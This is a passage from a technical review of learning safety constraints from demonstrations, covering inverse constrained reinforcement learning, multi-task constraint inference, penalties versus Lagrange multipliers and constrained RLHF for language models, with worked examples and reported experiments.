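They also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. First they used IRL on walks across the empty space to learn a reward for short routes. They then divided the floor into one-foot squares and inferred constraints from the walks with the obstacle present. The method detected the obstacle in the middle. It did not mark every square the obstacle covered, although the squares it did mark made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three empty squares.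 A lower minimum would have filled in the missing squares, but it would probably also have added more false ones.

The method cannot learn a constraint that any demonstration breaks. If one volunteer had stepped on the edge of the obstacle, the learner would have had to treat that square as permitted.

Checking every state and action is impossible when there are infinitely many, as there are for a real robot. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list of candidates with a neural network. For any state and action, the network outputs a number $\zeta$ between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). Training alternates between teaching the agent the most rewarding behaviour that the current network permits and updating the network to raise $\zeta$ along the expert's trajectories and lower it along the agent's. An extra term favours values near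 1, to keep the network from forbidding more than necessary.

They began their test of transfer with a simulated four-legged robot that could walk backwards more easily than forwards but was not allowed to go far back. They then gave the constraint the network had learned to two other agents: a robot with two of its four legs disabled, and a simple point robot rewarded for moving in a circle. Both performed as well as an expert that had access to the rule.

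Two simpler methods did not transfer. One trained a classifier just once to distinguish the expert's behaviour from an unconstrained agent's. The other added $\log\zeta$ to the reward as a penalty, and had done as well as the main method on the original robot. After the transfer, neither method's agents broke the rule, but they earned less reward than an agent that ignored it, even though breaking the rule ended that agent's run. Anwar and colleagues conclude that both methods had forbidden too much. The learned penalty did interfere with the new task, but probably because it applied in too many places, not because it was too large.

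### A game between the robot and the rule

Kim and colleagues call constraints like these over-conservative: they forbid harmless behaviour merely because no demonstrator showed it. Their remedy is to learn one constraint from several tasks at once. They first set up the problem for a single task, as a game between two optimisation procedures. A policy player looks for a policy $\pi$ that earns as much as possible. A constraint player looks for a cost $c$ under which that policy looks as bad as possible compared with the expert's policy $\pi_E$:

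$$\min_\pi\;\max_{c,\;\lambda\ge0}\;\big[G_r(\pi_E)-G_r(\pi)\big]+\lambda\big[J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi_E)\big].$$

The first bracket is how much less reward the policy gets than the expert, and the second is how much more cost it incurs. In each round, the policy player solves a constrained problem with the current $c$, using the expert's cost as the threshold. The constraint player then chooses the $c$ that best separates all the policies so far from the expert. A small extra term keeps $c$ from changing sharply between rounds.

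If the kitchen robot starts without a rule, it walks straight across the patch. The constraint player responds by putting a cost on the patch, because the robot goes there and the woman does not, so the robot has to find another way. Kim and colleagues prove that one of these constraints leads to a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert. That policy's cost under the true rule exceeds the expert's by an amount that shrinks towards zero over the rounds. This holds for any safe expert, even one that is not optimal.

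The learned constraints are over-conservative because most learning algorithms keep some randomness in the policy, so the robot eventually goes everywhere it can. The constraint player then gains by putting a cost on every place the woman never visited, including the stove. This does no harm in her own task, but a robot later told to make soup would avoid the stove.

A demonstration of someone making soup settles the matter, because a rule against approaching the stove would make the cook guilty. The multi-task algorithm uses this as follows:

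1. Discard every candidate cost $c$ under which the demonstrator of any task $k$ has a total above zero.
2. For each task, find the policy that earns the most of that task's own reward $r_k$ while keeping the expected total of $c$ at or below zero. This step has a separate multiplier $\lambda_k$ for each task.
3. Pool the policies and the demonstrations from all the tasks, and pick the remaining $c$ that best separates the two groups.
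4. Return to step 2. After the last round, keep the constraint that does best on data set aside for checking.

The threshold is zero because a new task has no expert whose cost the robot could copy.

### A separate price for each task

Unlike a shared penalty, step 2 lets the multiplier differ between tasks. On the flower-bed map, let $c$ be the number of beds crossed minus one, so the rule of crossing at most one bed becomes $c\le0$. The planner can then use a multiplier of 2 in task 1, 20 in task 2 and 0.2 in task 3, and path B is the best choice each time.

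As Kim and colleagues point out, this also avoids a limitation proved by Lindner and colleagues, that a shared penalty may be unable to make the demonstrated coin toss optimal in two tasks. The proof assumes that the penalty is the same size in both tasks, but the multiplier on a constraint can differ between them. Suppose that passing the second household has a cost of ½ and passing the first has a cost of −½. If the multiplier is 0 in the task where both actions earn a reward of 1, and 1 in the task where only the second does, the two actions are equally good in each task, so the coin toss is optimal in both. However, a robot that always passed the first household would also satisfy this constraint, so the learner would need another cost function to protect both households.

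Separate multipliers do not solve task 4 either, if the rule is meant for every trip. This method limits an expected total, so the robot would still mix paths A and C, and no multiplier makes B its best option. To choose B, the planner has to enforce the limit on each trajectory.

### How many tasks are enough?

Kim and colleagues give two answers, depending on whether the designers want to recover the rule itself or only to behave well on average.

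A policy's visit frequencies $\rho(s,a)$ list how often it takes each action in each state. Its expected cost is the sum of $\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)$ over all state-action pairs. An optimal expert that could get more reward by breaking the rule will use up the whole allowance, so its expected cost is exactly zero. Each such expert gives one equation for the unknown values of $c$. If two experts both have zero expected cost, the difference between their visit frequencies is perpendicular to $c$, and enough such differences leave only one possible direction for $c$.

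By the identifiability lemma, this takes as many distinct experts as there are state-action pairs. Each expert must be optimal and held back by the rule, and none may be a mixture of the others. On a 10-by-10 grid with four moves, that means 400 different tasks. The scale of $c$ remains unknown, which doesn't matter because the multiplier adjusts to it.

The lemma as stated leaves out a cost that is equal everywhere. Visit frequencies always add up to the same total, so their differences are also orthogonal to this cost. To rule it out, the learner has to use the fact that the experts' costs are zero, not merely equal.

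Kim and colleagues consider full recovery too strong a goal, because a robot that never has a reason to enter the cellar does not need to know the rules there. Their second answer assumes that tasks come at random from a fixed distribution and that the experts keep to the rule on average. With enough tasks, an agent using the learned constraint earns nearly as much reward as the experts and violates the rule nearly as little, averaged over future tasks from the same distribution. The number of tasks needed grows with the square of the precision required, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

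This guarantee is weaker than the one in repeated IRL, which limits the number of surprises even if an adversary picks the tasks. A robot could be safe on average over a household's usual tasks and still break the rule badly in a rare one. But the robot does not need to choose tasks or ask anyone for corrections.

### Ants and a maze

The first experiments used a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, which earns reward for moving forwards. One rule limited its speed to 0.75, and another kept it on one side of a slanting line. The learner received 20 demonstrated trajectories and the quantity each rule restricted, so it only had to find the limit.

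The researchers compared their method with an adaptation of Chou and colleagues' method. The original was impractical for trajectories of over 1,000 steps with 30 numbers describing each state, so the adaptation used reinforcement learning instead of hit-and-run sampling to find more rewarding trajectories, and a regression instead of the integer program. The adaptation ran only once, while the game ran for ten rounds. The figures are averages over three training runs.

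| Rule | Method | Error in the rule | Reward compared with the expert | Violation compared with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Game, round 1 | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Position | Game, round 10 | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Position | Single pass | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Speed | Game, round 1 | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Speed | Game, round 10 | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed | Single pass | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

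By round 10, the game had recovered both rules almost exactly. For the speed rule, the first round was about as inaccurate as the single pass, which suggests that repetition made the difference. Once the robot obeys a first guess at the rule, its new behaviour shows where the guess is wrong. The comparison is weaker evidence about the original algorithm, since the researchers had replaced both of its main parts. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the game no longer recovered the rules exactly, but the robot it trained earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe.

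The maze experiment is the main test of learning from several tasks. Ant had to cross a maze from one of two starting points on the left to one of ten goals on the right. It could pass through the walls, but each step inside a wall incurred a cost that the learner never observed. The learner had demonstrations for all ten goals and represented the constraint as a neural network.

After one round, the robot matched the experts' reward and violations in all ten tasks, and after more rounds the network had learned roughly where the walls were. A network trained on one goal learned walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. The researchers also trained ten networks, one per goal, but neither the average nor the maximum of their outputs gave a sensible map. The tasks have to be in the same game so that each demonstrator can show that places the others never visited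 are allowed.

These results, again from three runs, support the claim that learning a constraint from several tasks makes it less over-conservative. The learner had seen demonstrations for every goal, so the experiment did not test new tasks. A correct map of the walls should help with an eleventh goal, but nobody tested this.

### When the demonstrators' rewards are unknown

All of these methods use information about what each demonstrator wanted, which recordings of ordinary traffic do not include. For example, one driver may be late for work and another may be looking for a parking space, but neither is labeled as such.

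Lindner and colleagues do without the rewards by giving up the inference from rejected alternatives. Their method, CoCoRL, assumes only that the demonstrators were safe. It summarises each demonstrated policy $\pi_i$ by its feature expectations $\mathbf f(\pi_i)$, the expected discounted totals of quantities such as time spent speeding. It then permits every policy whose features are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones:

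$$\mathcal S=\Big\{\pi:\ \mathbf f(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf f(\pi_i),\quad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1\Big\}.$$

Geometrically, this is the *convex hull* of the demonstrations, the shape a rubber band would take when stretched around them. Its flat sides are linear limits on the features, so an ordinary planner for constrained problems can use those limits with any new reward.

The proof of safety relies on the method's assumption that every cost is a weighted sum of the features. The cost of a permitted policy is then the same weighted average of the demonstrators' costs, and since each of those is within the limit, the average is too. This holds for any number of rules, and the demonstrators don't have to be good at their tasks. In practice, the learner has to estimate the features from a finite number of trajectories, so the guarantee is approximate.

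The method can be very cautious. Suppose one driver speeds 20% of the time and never gets too close to other cars, while another never speeds but gets too close 20% of the time. CoCoRL permits a car that does each 10% of the time, because that is an average of the two drivers. A car that does neither is not, so the basic method rejects it. Driving more slowly can't break a speed limit, but the method does not assume that less of a feature is safer. Lindner and colleagues prove that without further assumptions $\mathcal S$ is the largest set that anyone can guarantee to be safe, because for any policy outside it, some set of rules fits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy.

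Kim and colleagues object that a robot limited in this way just replays what the experts did, so it cannot generalise meaningfully and might do extremely badly at a new task. How far this is true depends on the features. If every state-action pair has its own feature, a permitted policy has to go where the demonstrators went, and as often, so the objection is right. If the features only count violations of each kind, two very different routes can have the same counts, which is how CoCoRL managed to drive straight on at the intersection after seeing only left and right turns. The designers therefore have to know in advance which quantities the rules might depend on. If they leave one out, nothing stops the robot from breaking a rule that depends on it.

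More demonstrations make the method less cautious. If drivers are optimal, their rewards come from the same distribution as future tasks, and all the rewards are weighted sums of the features, the best permitted policy eventually becomes as good as the best safe one. This is because the safe set has a limited number of corners and an optimal driver's behavior usually lies at one of them, so enough drivers will show every corner that matters. For a set with 16 corners, the bound gives 810 drivers as enough for a 90% probability that the best permitted policy matches the best safe one. The number of corners can grow very quickly as designers add features, so including every quantity that might be relevant can greatly increase the number of drivers needed.

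### Splitting a learned reward

There is a middle way between knowing the task reward and ignoring it. A designer who does not know how much a waiter cares about reaching a table quickly may still know that the waiter's task concerns the position of the tray and not its tilt. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, build on this kind of knowledge. They assume that the reward behind a demonstration is a sum

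$$r=r_p+r_c,$$

where $r_p$ is the task reward and the remainder $r_c$ reflects the rules. Ordinary IRL learns the total $r$ from the demonstrations. The designers supply the features that the task reward may use, and the algorithm looks for the $r_p$ built from those features whose policy comes closest to the policy for the total reward. Closeness is again a KL divergence, this time between the actions that the two policies would choose. Whatever this $r_p$ cannot account for becomes $r_c$.

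The aim is to attribute as much of the behaviour as possible to the task. In the earlier example of deliveries to the north, a task reward based on distance to the destination would explain the preference for northern cells, leaving only the avoidance of flower beds unexplained. How well this separates the task from the rules depends on the features the designers choose. If the waiter also wants to stay near the kitchen and no task feature reflects this, the robot treats that preference as a rule.

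To use the remainder in a new task, Jang and colleagues turn it into a cost $c=-r_c$ and set the threshold to the highest cost of any step in the demonstrations:

$$\xi=\max_{(s,a)\ \text{demonstrated}}\,-r_c(s,a).$$

If the demonstrated steps have costs of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, the threshold is 0.4. The robot then maximises the new task's reward subject to this threshold, with a multiplier that adjusts to the new reward.

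The threshold rule accepts everything the demonstrators did, so it is sensitive to the worst moment in the data. One waiter who tips the tray to 25 degrees permanently raises the limit. If all the waiters happen to keep their trays within 5 degrees, the robot may learn a limit much stricter than the real one. The planning step also enforces the limit only on the average cost over the steps, so a robot could exceed it at one step if it is careful at many others.

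In the main test, a simulated tray had to carry an object to a goal without tilting it more than 15 degrees. The learner received 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. The researchers then tested it in 6,000 environments with three types of object. Half of the environments had starting points and goals unlike the demonstrated ones. Two other tests involved wiping and following a wall. The method's largest gain across the three tests was a 72% higher success rate in new situations than the next best of five alternatives. A real robot arm also carried trays with new objects and followed a wall.

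### Caution and reward in one score

A learned constraint usually gives a degree of doubt instead of a yes or no, so the robot has to decide how much doubt to accept. The network of Anwar and colleagues rates a trajectory by multiplying the values of $\zeta$ for its steps, so 100 steps that each look 95% safe get a rating of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, criticise this kind of rating as too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. A single unfamiliar step can give a whole trajectory a bad rating, so the robot becomes too cautious and never learns how to get back to safety after a mistake. A trajectory with a very high reward can also look promising even if the network's ratings of some of its steps are neutral at best.

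Their algorithm, SafeQIL, judges single steps instead. A network estimates the probability $\varphi(s)$ that a state resembles those in the demonstrations. In a familiar state the robot receives mostly the task reward $r$, and in an unfamiliar one it receives mostly a penalty:

$$R=\varphi(s)\,r(s,a)+\big(1-\varphi(s)\big)\log\varphi(s).$$

The robot learns a *Q-value* for each action, the total of $R$ that it can expect after taking it. An action that leads from an unfamiliar state back to a familiar one has a higher Q-value than one that leads further away, so the robot learns to recover. If an action in an unfamiliar state has a Q-value above the value at the nearest demonstrated state, training also pushes that Q-value down. This keeps the robot from rating an untested shortcut above what the experts did.

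The second measure is needed because the formula for $R$ again combines reward and caution in a single score. In a state with $\varphi=0.1$, a task reward of 10 gives a score of about −1.1, so the robot has reason to stay away. If the task reward for the same step is 100, the score is about +7.9. The cap on Q-values counteracts this, but Papadopoulos and Vouros enforce it only in expectation, so single actions can still exceed it.

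SafeQIL learns Q-values rather than the rule itself. These depend on the reward of the task it was trained on, so a robot with a new job has to learn new ones. The network that recognises familiar states could be reused, but it only reflects where the demonstrators went, so if they never cooked, it would classify the stove as unsafe.

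## Whether a better cost function would do instead

A designer could reasonably argue that a single score with the right penalties makes separate constraints unnecessary. Planners usually enforce a limit by turning it into a penalty, such as the 20 per broken plate for clearing the table, so solving a constrained problem amounts to finding a penalty of the right size. If fixed penalties fail on new tasks, perhaps their designers just chose or learned the wrong values.

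### What duality guarantees

For a single task, the reply is correct. Take any multiplier $\lambda$, find the best policy for the penalised reward, and add back the price of the allowance $\xi$:

$$D(\lambda)=\max_\pi\big[G_r(\pi)-\lambda J_c(\pi)\big]+\lambda\xi.$$

$D(\lambda)$ is never lower than the return of a feasible policy, because the penalty subtracted for such a policy is at most $\lambda\xi$, and $\lambda\xi$ is added back. In the table-clearing example, the tall stack is worth $10-0.1\lambda$, two trips are worth 8, and $\xi$ is 0.05. This gives $D(10)=9.5$, $D(20)=9$ and $D(30)=9.5$. The lowest value, 9, equals the return of the best feasible policy. Yue and colleagues cite a 2019 theorem by Paternain and colleagues that the lowest value of $D$ always equals the best feasible return if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly below the limit.

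The theorem is about values, so even the right penalty may not pick out the best policy, as in the coin toss example. The theorem also covers only limits on an expected total, so it does not help with task 4 on the flower-bed map if the rule must hold on every trip.

Both sides accept all of this, but they disagree about what happens when the task changes and somebody has to reset the multiplier. To work out that the penalty for breaking a plate should be 40 when guests are waiting, the robot needs the new reward, an estimate of how many plates each plan breaks, the cost of a broken plate as a separate quantity, and the threshold.

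A robot that has stored only a penalty of 20 per broken plate cannot recover the threshold from it, because the penalty is 20 whether the owner accepts one broken plate in twenty meals or one in fifty. The owner could raise the penalty by hand whenever too many plates break, but then she is doing the planner's job by trial and error, and real plates break in the process.

### A penalty large enough for every task

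Strict rules are easier to turn into penalties. If the owner wants no broken plates at all, any penalty above 20 makes the robot take two trips, and any penalty above 40 makes it do so even when guests are waiting, so the designers could set the penalty to 1,000 and never adjust it.

A similar penalty solves the flower-bed map. If the penalty is zero for the first marked cell on a trip and $w$ for each one after that, B and C incur no penalty, and B beats C in every task. B beats A if $w$ is above 1 in task 1, 10 in task 2, 0.1 in task 3 and 0.5 in task 4. Setting $w$ to 11 therefore makes the robot take B in all four tasks, which no single penalty per bed could do. So part of the earlier failure came from the shape of the cost function, not from using one.

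But to write this cost, the designers had to know that the limit is one bed, and the robot has to count beds, so the cost is the same constraint in a different form. The cost also stops working if a task's rewards are large enough. With rewards of 1,000, 800 and 500, a penalty of 11 no longer keeps the robot off path A. And no cost of this kind can avoid the problem in Proposition 2, where the best permitted behaviour in two tasks with different rewards is a coin toss.

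A very large penalty can stop the robot from doing the job at all when it can't avoid every risk. Suppose even the most careful way of clearing the table breaks a plate once in a thousand meals. With a penalty of 100 per plate, the job is still worth $8-0.1=7.9$. With a penalty of 10,000, it is worth $8-10=-2$, so the robot leaves the dishes. A limit of one broken plate in twenty meals would have allowed it to clear the table.

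### Learning the rule and its price together

The designers may not know the limit, in which case the robot has to learn the cost from demonstrations. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ordinary IRL can do this as well as the more elaborate methods for learning constraints. They start from the game of Kim and colleagues, in which one player chooses a cost, another a multiplier and a third a policy, and they remove the multiplier:

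$$\max_{c}\;\min_\pi\;\big[G_{r-c}(\pi_E)-G_{r-c}(\pi)\big].$$

The first part of their theorem says that the game has the same value with or without the multiplier if the set of candidate costs includes every non-negative multiple of each of its members. For example, a cost of 1 per plate with a multiplier of 20 is the same as a cost of 20 with a multiplier of 1, so a learner that can choose either cost doesn't need a multiplier. The second part says that any solution found by ordinary IRL also solves the constraint-learning problem, provided that the set of policies is compact and that rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same fixed features, with any positive or negative weights.

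The first condition excludes networks like the one Anwar and colleagues used, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. It also conflicts with the guarantee of Kim and colleagues, whose proof requires a bounded set of costs. Hugessen and colleagues accept this because such guarantees often don't apply to learners that use large neural networks anyway.

The experiments tested the idea on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of a track. The full version of the method sets no upper limit on costs but pulls the costs of demonstrated steps towards zero. It estimates future reward and future cost with separate networks. It also resets part of the learner from time to time. The task reward is there from the start while the cost keeps changing, so the robot can get stuck in behaviour it learned before the cost reflected the rule.

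Hugessen and colleagues used an implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method as the baseline, with five training runs per robot. They measured how much reward each robot earned before its first violation and how many episodes contained a violation, and summarised each measure with four statistics. The full version earned significantly more reward than the baseline on all four statistics and had significantly fewer episodes with violations on three. A plainer version that clipped costs to a fixed range also had fewer episodes with violations on three of the four, but its gains in reward were not always significant.

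In another test, 20, 50 or 80% of the expert's trajectories broke the rule. Both methods still kept violations near zero, and the simpler one earned significantly more only in the 20% case.

Results varied a lot between runs, and the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms. The older method performed poorly when the researchers ran it with their own algorithm. They conclude that IRL can compete with constraint learning, but they don't claim it is always better.

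More surprisingly, they say that for a new task, designers can use the learned function as a constraint and let the planner find a new multiplier, instead of keeping the learned penalty at its old weight. Their experiments do not cover this step, because they tested the robots on the tasks the robots had learned from. But the recommendation means that their argument supports a simpler way of learning constraints, not a fixed shared cost.

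Converting a reward correction into a constraint also needs some care, because the correction can explain a demonstration without resembling a rule. If the learner subtracts 10 from the tall stack and 8 from two trips, every plan is worth zero, so all of them are optimal, including the demonstrated one. If the same correction were used as a constraint with a limit of zero, it would forbid both plans. This is a good reason to pull the cost of demonstrated steps towards zero, as Hugessen and colleagues do.

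If the demonstrators occasionally break a plate, the designers also need a limit in the same units as the learned cost. They could use the demonstrators' average cost per meal. People who follow the coin-toss policy break 0.05 plates per meal, so the limit would be 1 if the learned cost is 20 per plate and 2 if it is 40. Either limit works when used with its own scale.

### What happens if nobody resets the weight

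Yue and colleagues tested what happens when designers skip the conversion and add the learned penalty, unchanged, to a new reward. They work through a small example on a grid of ten cells. The goal pays 10, the discount factor is 0.7, and a forbidden cell lies on the straight route. Just before that cell, the robot compares walking on with going round:

| | Walking on | Going round |
|---|---|---|
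| Goal pays 10, penalty 3 | $0.7\times7-3=1.9$ | 2.4 |
| Goal pays 20, penalty 3 | $0.7\times14-3=6.8$ | 4.0 |

In the second case, Yue and colleagues also made some moves less reliable, which lowers the value of the detour. Doubling the reward would have been enough, since the detour would then be worth 4.8. The smallest penalty that keeps the robot off the forbidden cell rises from 2.5 to 5.

Their main experiments used four 7-by-7 grids. The learner saw tasks with a goal reward of 1, and the test tasks had goal rewards of 2, 7, 7 and 15. The robot also moved at random 10% of the time in the tests, up from 5%. The learned penalties led to unsafe policies in the new tasks. The learned constraints reduced violations to zero, and the robot's reward approached the expert's.

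With two changes at once, and some of them large, these tests can't show how much of the failure came from the reward. A further test on one of the grids changed only the reward, in small steps, and allowed a small expected cost:

| Reward at the goal | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned penalty | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Learned constraint | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

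Lindner and colleagues suspected that the penalties in their intersection experiment had the wrong magnitude, but they did not test other magnitudes. The result here supplies the missing evidence, because the rule, the map and the penalty stay the same and the penalty stops working once the reward has risen by somewhere between 40 and 60%.

The only reward in these grids is at the goal, so if it doubles, someone who knows this can double the penalty and the robot will behave as before, provided the way it moves hasn't changed. But this amounts to resetting the multiplier by hand. It also works only when the new reward is a multiple of the old one, as in tasks 1 to 3 on the flower-bed map but not in task 4.

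The real comparison is between a fixed weight and one that the planner recomputes. Hugessen and colleagues propose the second kind, so the two papers agree more than their titles suggest.

Yue and colleagues also ran one test with a simulated two-legged robot. The new task raised the reward by 10% and added noise to the robot's observations. The learned penalty again failed to prevent violations, and the learned constraint transferred better. Because the reward changed so little, the noise may have mattered more. The result also comes from only three runs.

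A learned constraint can also fail when actions start to have different effects. Suppose a visit to a forbidden cell has a true cost of 1, the limit on the expected cost is 0.8, and the learner has learned a cost of 0.85. In the original task, a robot that heads for the cell always arrives, so the learned cost is enough to stop it. In a new task, the robot slips sideways one time in ten and misses the cell. The learned expected cost of heading for the cell is now $0.9\times0.85=0.765$, which is within the limit, so the robot heads there even though the true expected cost is 0.9, which is over the limit.

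Yue and colleagues point out that a change in reward alone does not undermine a learned limit on expected cost in this way. Their guarantee for strict rules covers only actions that would have been worthwhile in both the old task and the new one. If nobody had a reason to enter the cellar in the old task, the demonstrations do not show whether the robot may enter it.

Safety alone is also easy to achieve, because the designers could forbid everything that no demonstrator did. To show that the robot will do its new job nearly as well as the true rule allows, the proof requires that actions have similar effects in both tasks and that the learned cost already work well with the new reward.

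### Giving the cost function the task

The robot wouldn't have to recompute anything if its cost function took the task as an input and returned 20 per plate for an ordinary meal and 40 when guests are waiting. Mehrdad and colleagues similarly propose that the nervous system adjusts its costs to the task.

A cost function that depends on the task can penalise a robot for tilting a full cup while carrying it across the room, but allow the tilt when the robot needs to pour. A shared constraint that limited tilt in every task would make pouring impossible. The function also gives the robot its cost immediately, so the robot does not have to practise a new task while a multiplier settles.

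*Meta-inverse reinforcement learning* is one way to build such a function. The learner trains on demonstrations of many tasks so that it can infer the reward for a new task from very few demonstrations. Kim and colleagues cite 2019 papers by Xu and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues among earlier work on IRL with several tasks. The learner still needs some information about the new task, such as a demonstration or a description, and it has to generalise from the tasks it has seen.

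The flower-bed map shows how that can go wrong. With an ordinary penalty per bed, values of 2, 20 and 0.2 make the robot take path B in tasks 1, 2 and 3. A learner could fit these values equally well with a fifth of A's reward or with the difference between A's and B's rewards. Suppose a new task has rewards of 10, 5 and 1 for paths A, B and C. The robot takes B if the penalty is between 2.5 and 4. The first formula gives 2, so the robot takes A and breaks the rule. The second gives 5, so it takes C and gets a reward of 1 instead of 5. More demonstrations of the training tasks would not have helped the learner choose between the formulas, because both fit those tasks exactly.

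The right penalty for a task is the multiplier that a planner would find by solving the constrained problem. A network that outputs this penalty estimates it from the solutions to earlier planning problems, which is reasonable if the new problem resembles the old ones. Its designers would also need to know the constraint to check the estimate.

Letting the function depend on the task has a further drawback. Training on several tasks probably helped in Glazer and colleagues' work because a single function had to fit them all. A function that can treat every task differently is less likely to separate the shared rule from the aims of each task. In the extreme, it learns one cost for deliveries to the north and another for deliveries to the south, neither of which applies to deliveries to the east.

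In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the cost function a different input, the text of the rule. A language model interprets the rule and the system predicts how much each step violates it, so nobody has to program a cost for every new rule. The constraint still determines how much the rule counts against the reward, through a multiplier that adapts to keep the total predicted cost within a budget.

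### Language models as a test case

Language models face a similar problem, because one model has to answer very different requests under the same rules. In the usual training method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. Because each answer gets a single score, a harmful answer can still score well if it is very helpful.

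Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two. People judged which answer was more helpful and, separately, which was less harmful. The first set of judgments trained a reward model $r$ and the second a cost model $c$. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, the cost model also learns from labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe, which push its output below zero for safe answers and above zero for unsafe ones. Leaving out a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, the training problem is

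$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[r(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le\tau,$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's answer and $\tau$ is the threshold.

The limit applies to the average cost over all prompts, so good behaviour on one prompt can offset bad behaviour on another. Suppose the limit is zero and the model gives 99 safe answers with a cost of −1 each and one dangerous answer with a cost of 50. The average is −0.49, so the model meets the limit. The problem setup allows this result, but that does not mean that models trained this way often behave like this.

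The algorithm also has just one multiplier, which it adjusts during training according to a moving average of the cost model's outputs. It therefore gives harm the same weight for a request for a recipe as for a question about overdoses. Kim and colleagues' method has a separate multiplier for each task, but a language model would need one for each prompt, and the number of possible prompts is unlimited. A network that predicted the multiplier from the prompt would again make the cost depend on the task, with the same need for familiar examples.

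*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends this design to models that also handle images, and still sets the multiplier from a moving average of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two methods that replace the limit on average cost: HC-RLHF, which aims for a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and sets the balance between reward and cost while the model writes its answer. In principle, this would let an operator change the multiplier for a new use without retraining the model.

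*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes that an agent learn both a reward and a set of constraints from good and bad examples, with multipliers that adapt during training. The paper's experiment is much simpler. An agent reads sentences such as "You are in room (2, 3)" and walks across a 5-by-5 grid to a goal with a reward of 1, avoiding a dangerous room. After 100 rounds of training, a second room becomes dangerous.

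The learned constraint is a probability of danger for each room and direction. The agent pays 0.5 times that probability at each step, so in practice the experiment uses a fixed penalty. The researchers compared it with no penalty and with a hand-written one. These are the results for agents based on DistilBERT, a small language model, averaged over ten trials:

| Penalty | Safe arrivals, before and after the change | Violations per episode, before and after |
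|---|---|---|
| Learned | 20%, 20% | 0, 0 |
| None | 30%, 29% | 1.34, 2.18 |
| Hand-written | 90%, 90% | 0.08, 0.04 |

The agent with the learned penalty never entered a dangerous room, but it rarely reached the goal either. The standard deviation was 40 percentage points, as it would be if two of the ten trials always succeeded and the other eight always failed. The hand-written penalty had the same weight of 0.5 and did far better, so the weight was probably not the problem. The learned values may have discouraged the agent from moving through harmless rooms.

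The experiment barely tests whether a fixed weight transfers, because the reward never changed and the learner received new examples after the second room became dangerous. The agent also had no reason to break the rule, since on this grid it can walk around both rooms without taking any extra steps. Testing the weight would require a shortcut through the dangerous room and a reward that favors the shortcut more in some tasks than in others.

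## When constraints are hard to specify

The hand-written penalty in Chua and colleagues' grid worked because the designers could specify which room was dangerous. An owner who tells a robot not to startle people can't specify what to avoid as easily. A sudden movement near someone's head can startle them, and so can a slow one from behind, but a person who sees either coming may not be bothered.

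In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) give a robot bartender a rule of this kind. Its arm must bring a customer a drink without coming too close or making large sweeping motions, which the customer could see as aggressive. They represented this rule as a box around the customer that the arm may not enter. From five human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality, the learner found 15 numbers that describe the edges of this box, the positions of the bar and its cabinet, and the limits on how the hand may tilt.

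A learner can find the size of a box once somebody has decided that the rule is a box. But a box does not account for how fast the arm moves or whether the customer is looking at it. If those things matter, more demonstrations will not help, because they can only move the box's edges.

### Rules without a natural threshold

It is hard to specify a constraint that keeps a robot arm from making people uneasy, because unease grows gradually as the arm approaches, whereas a plate is either broken or whole. A minimum distance of 40 cm rules out a plan that passes at 39 cm and allows one that passes at 41 cm, though nobody would notice the difference.

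A cost that rises as the arm gets closer describes the person's reaction better than a strict limit does, but a large enough task reward could still bring the arm very close to the person's face. The designers could combine the two by setting a strict limit at a distance nobody would accept and adding a gradual cost beyond it, though they would still have to choose the limit.

### Rules that hold for part of a task

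A robot that moves a clamp along a pipe has to keep the clamp aligned with the pipe, but only after the clamp reaches it. A learner that looks for constraints that hold throughout the demonstration would miss this one, because the clamp starts at a different angle.

Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide a single demonstration into subtasks. Each subtask has a goal and a set of constraints that apply only during that subtask. Nobody tells the algorithm how many subtasks there are or where they begin, so it improves a guess by repeating these steps:

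1. Assign each step of the demonstration to a subtask. Subtasks that already have many steps are more likely to get another, but there is always some chance of starting a new one. The assignment also depends on how well the subtask's goal and constraints explain the demonstrated action.
2. Choose a goal for each subtask from the states assigned to it.
3. Find features that stay nearly constant during the subtask, such as the clamp's distance from the pipe's centre line. Each such feature $f$ gives a constraint $|f-\hat f|\le\zeta$, where $\hat f$ is its average and $\zeta$ is a tolerance. The subtask gets either all of these constraints or none.

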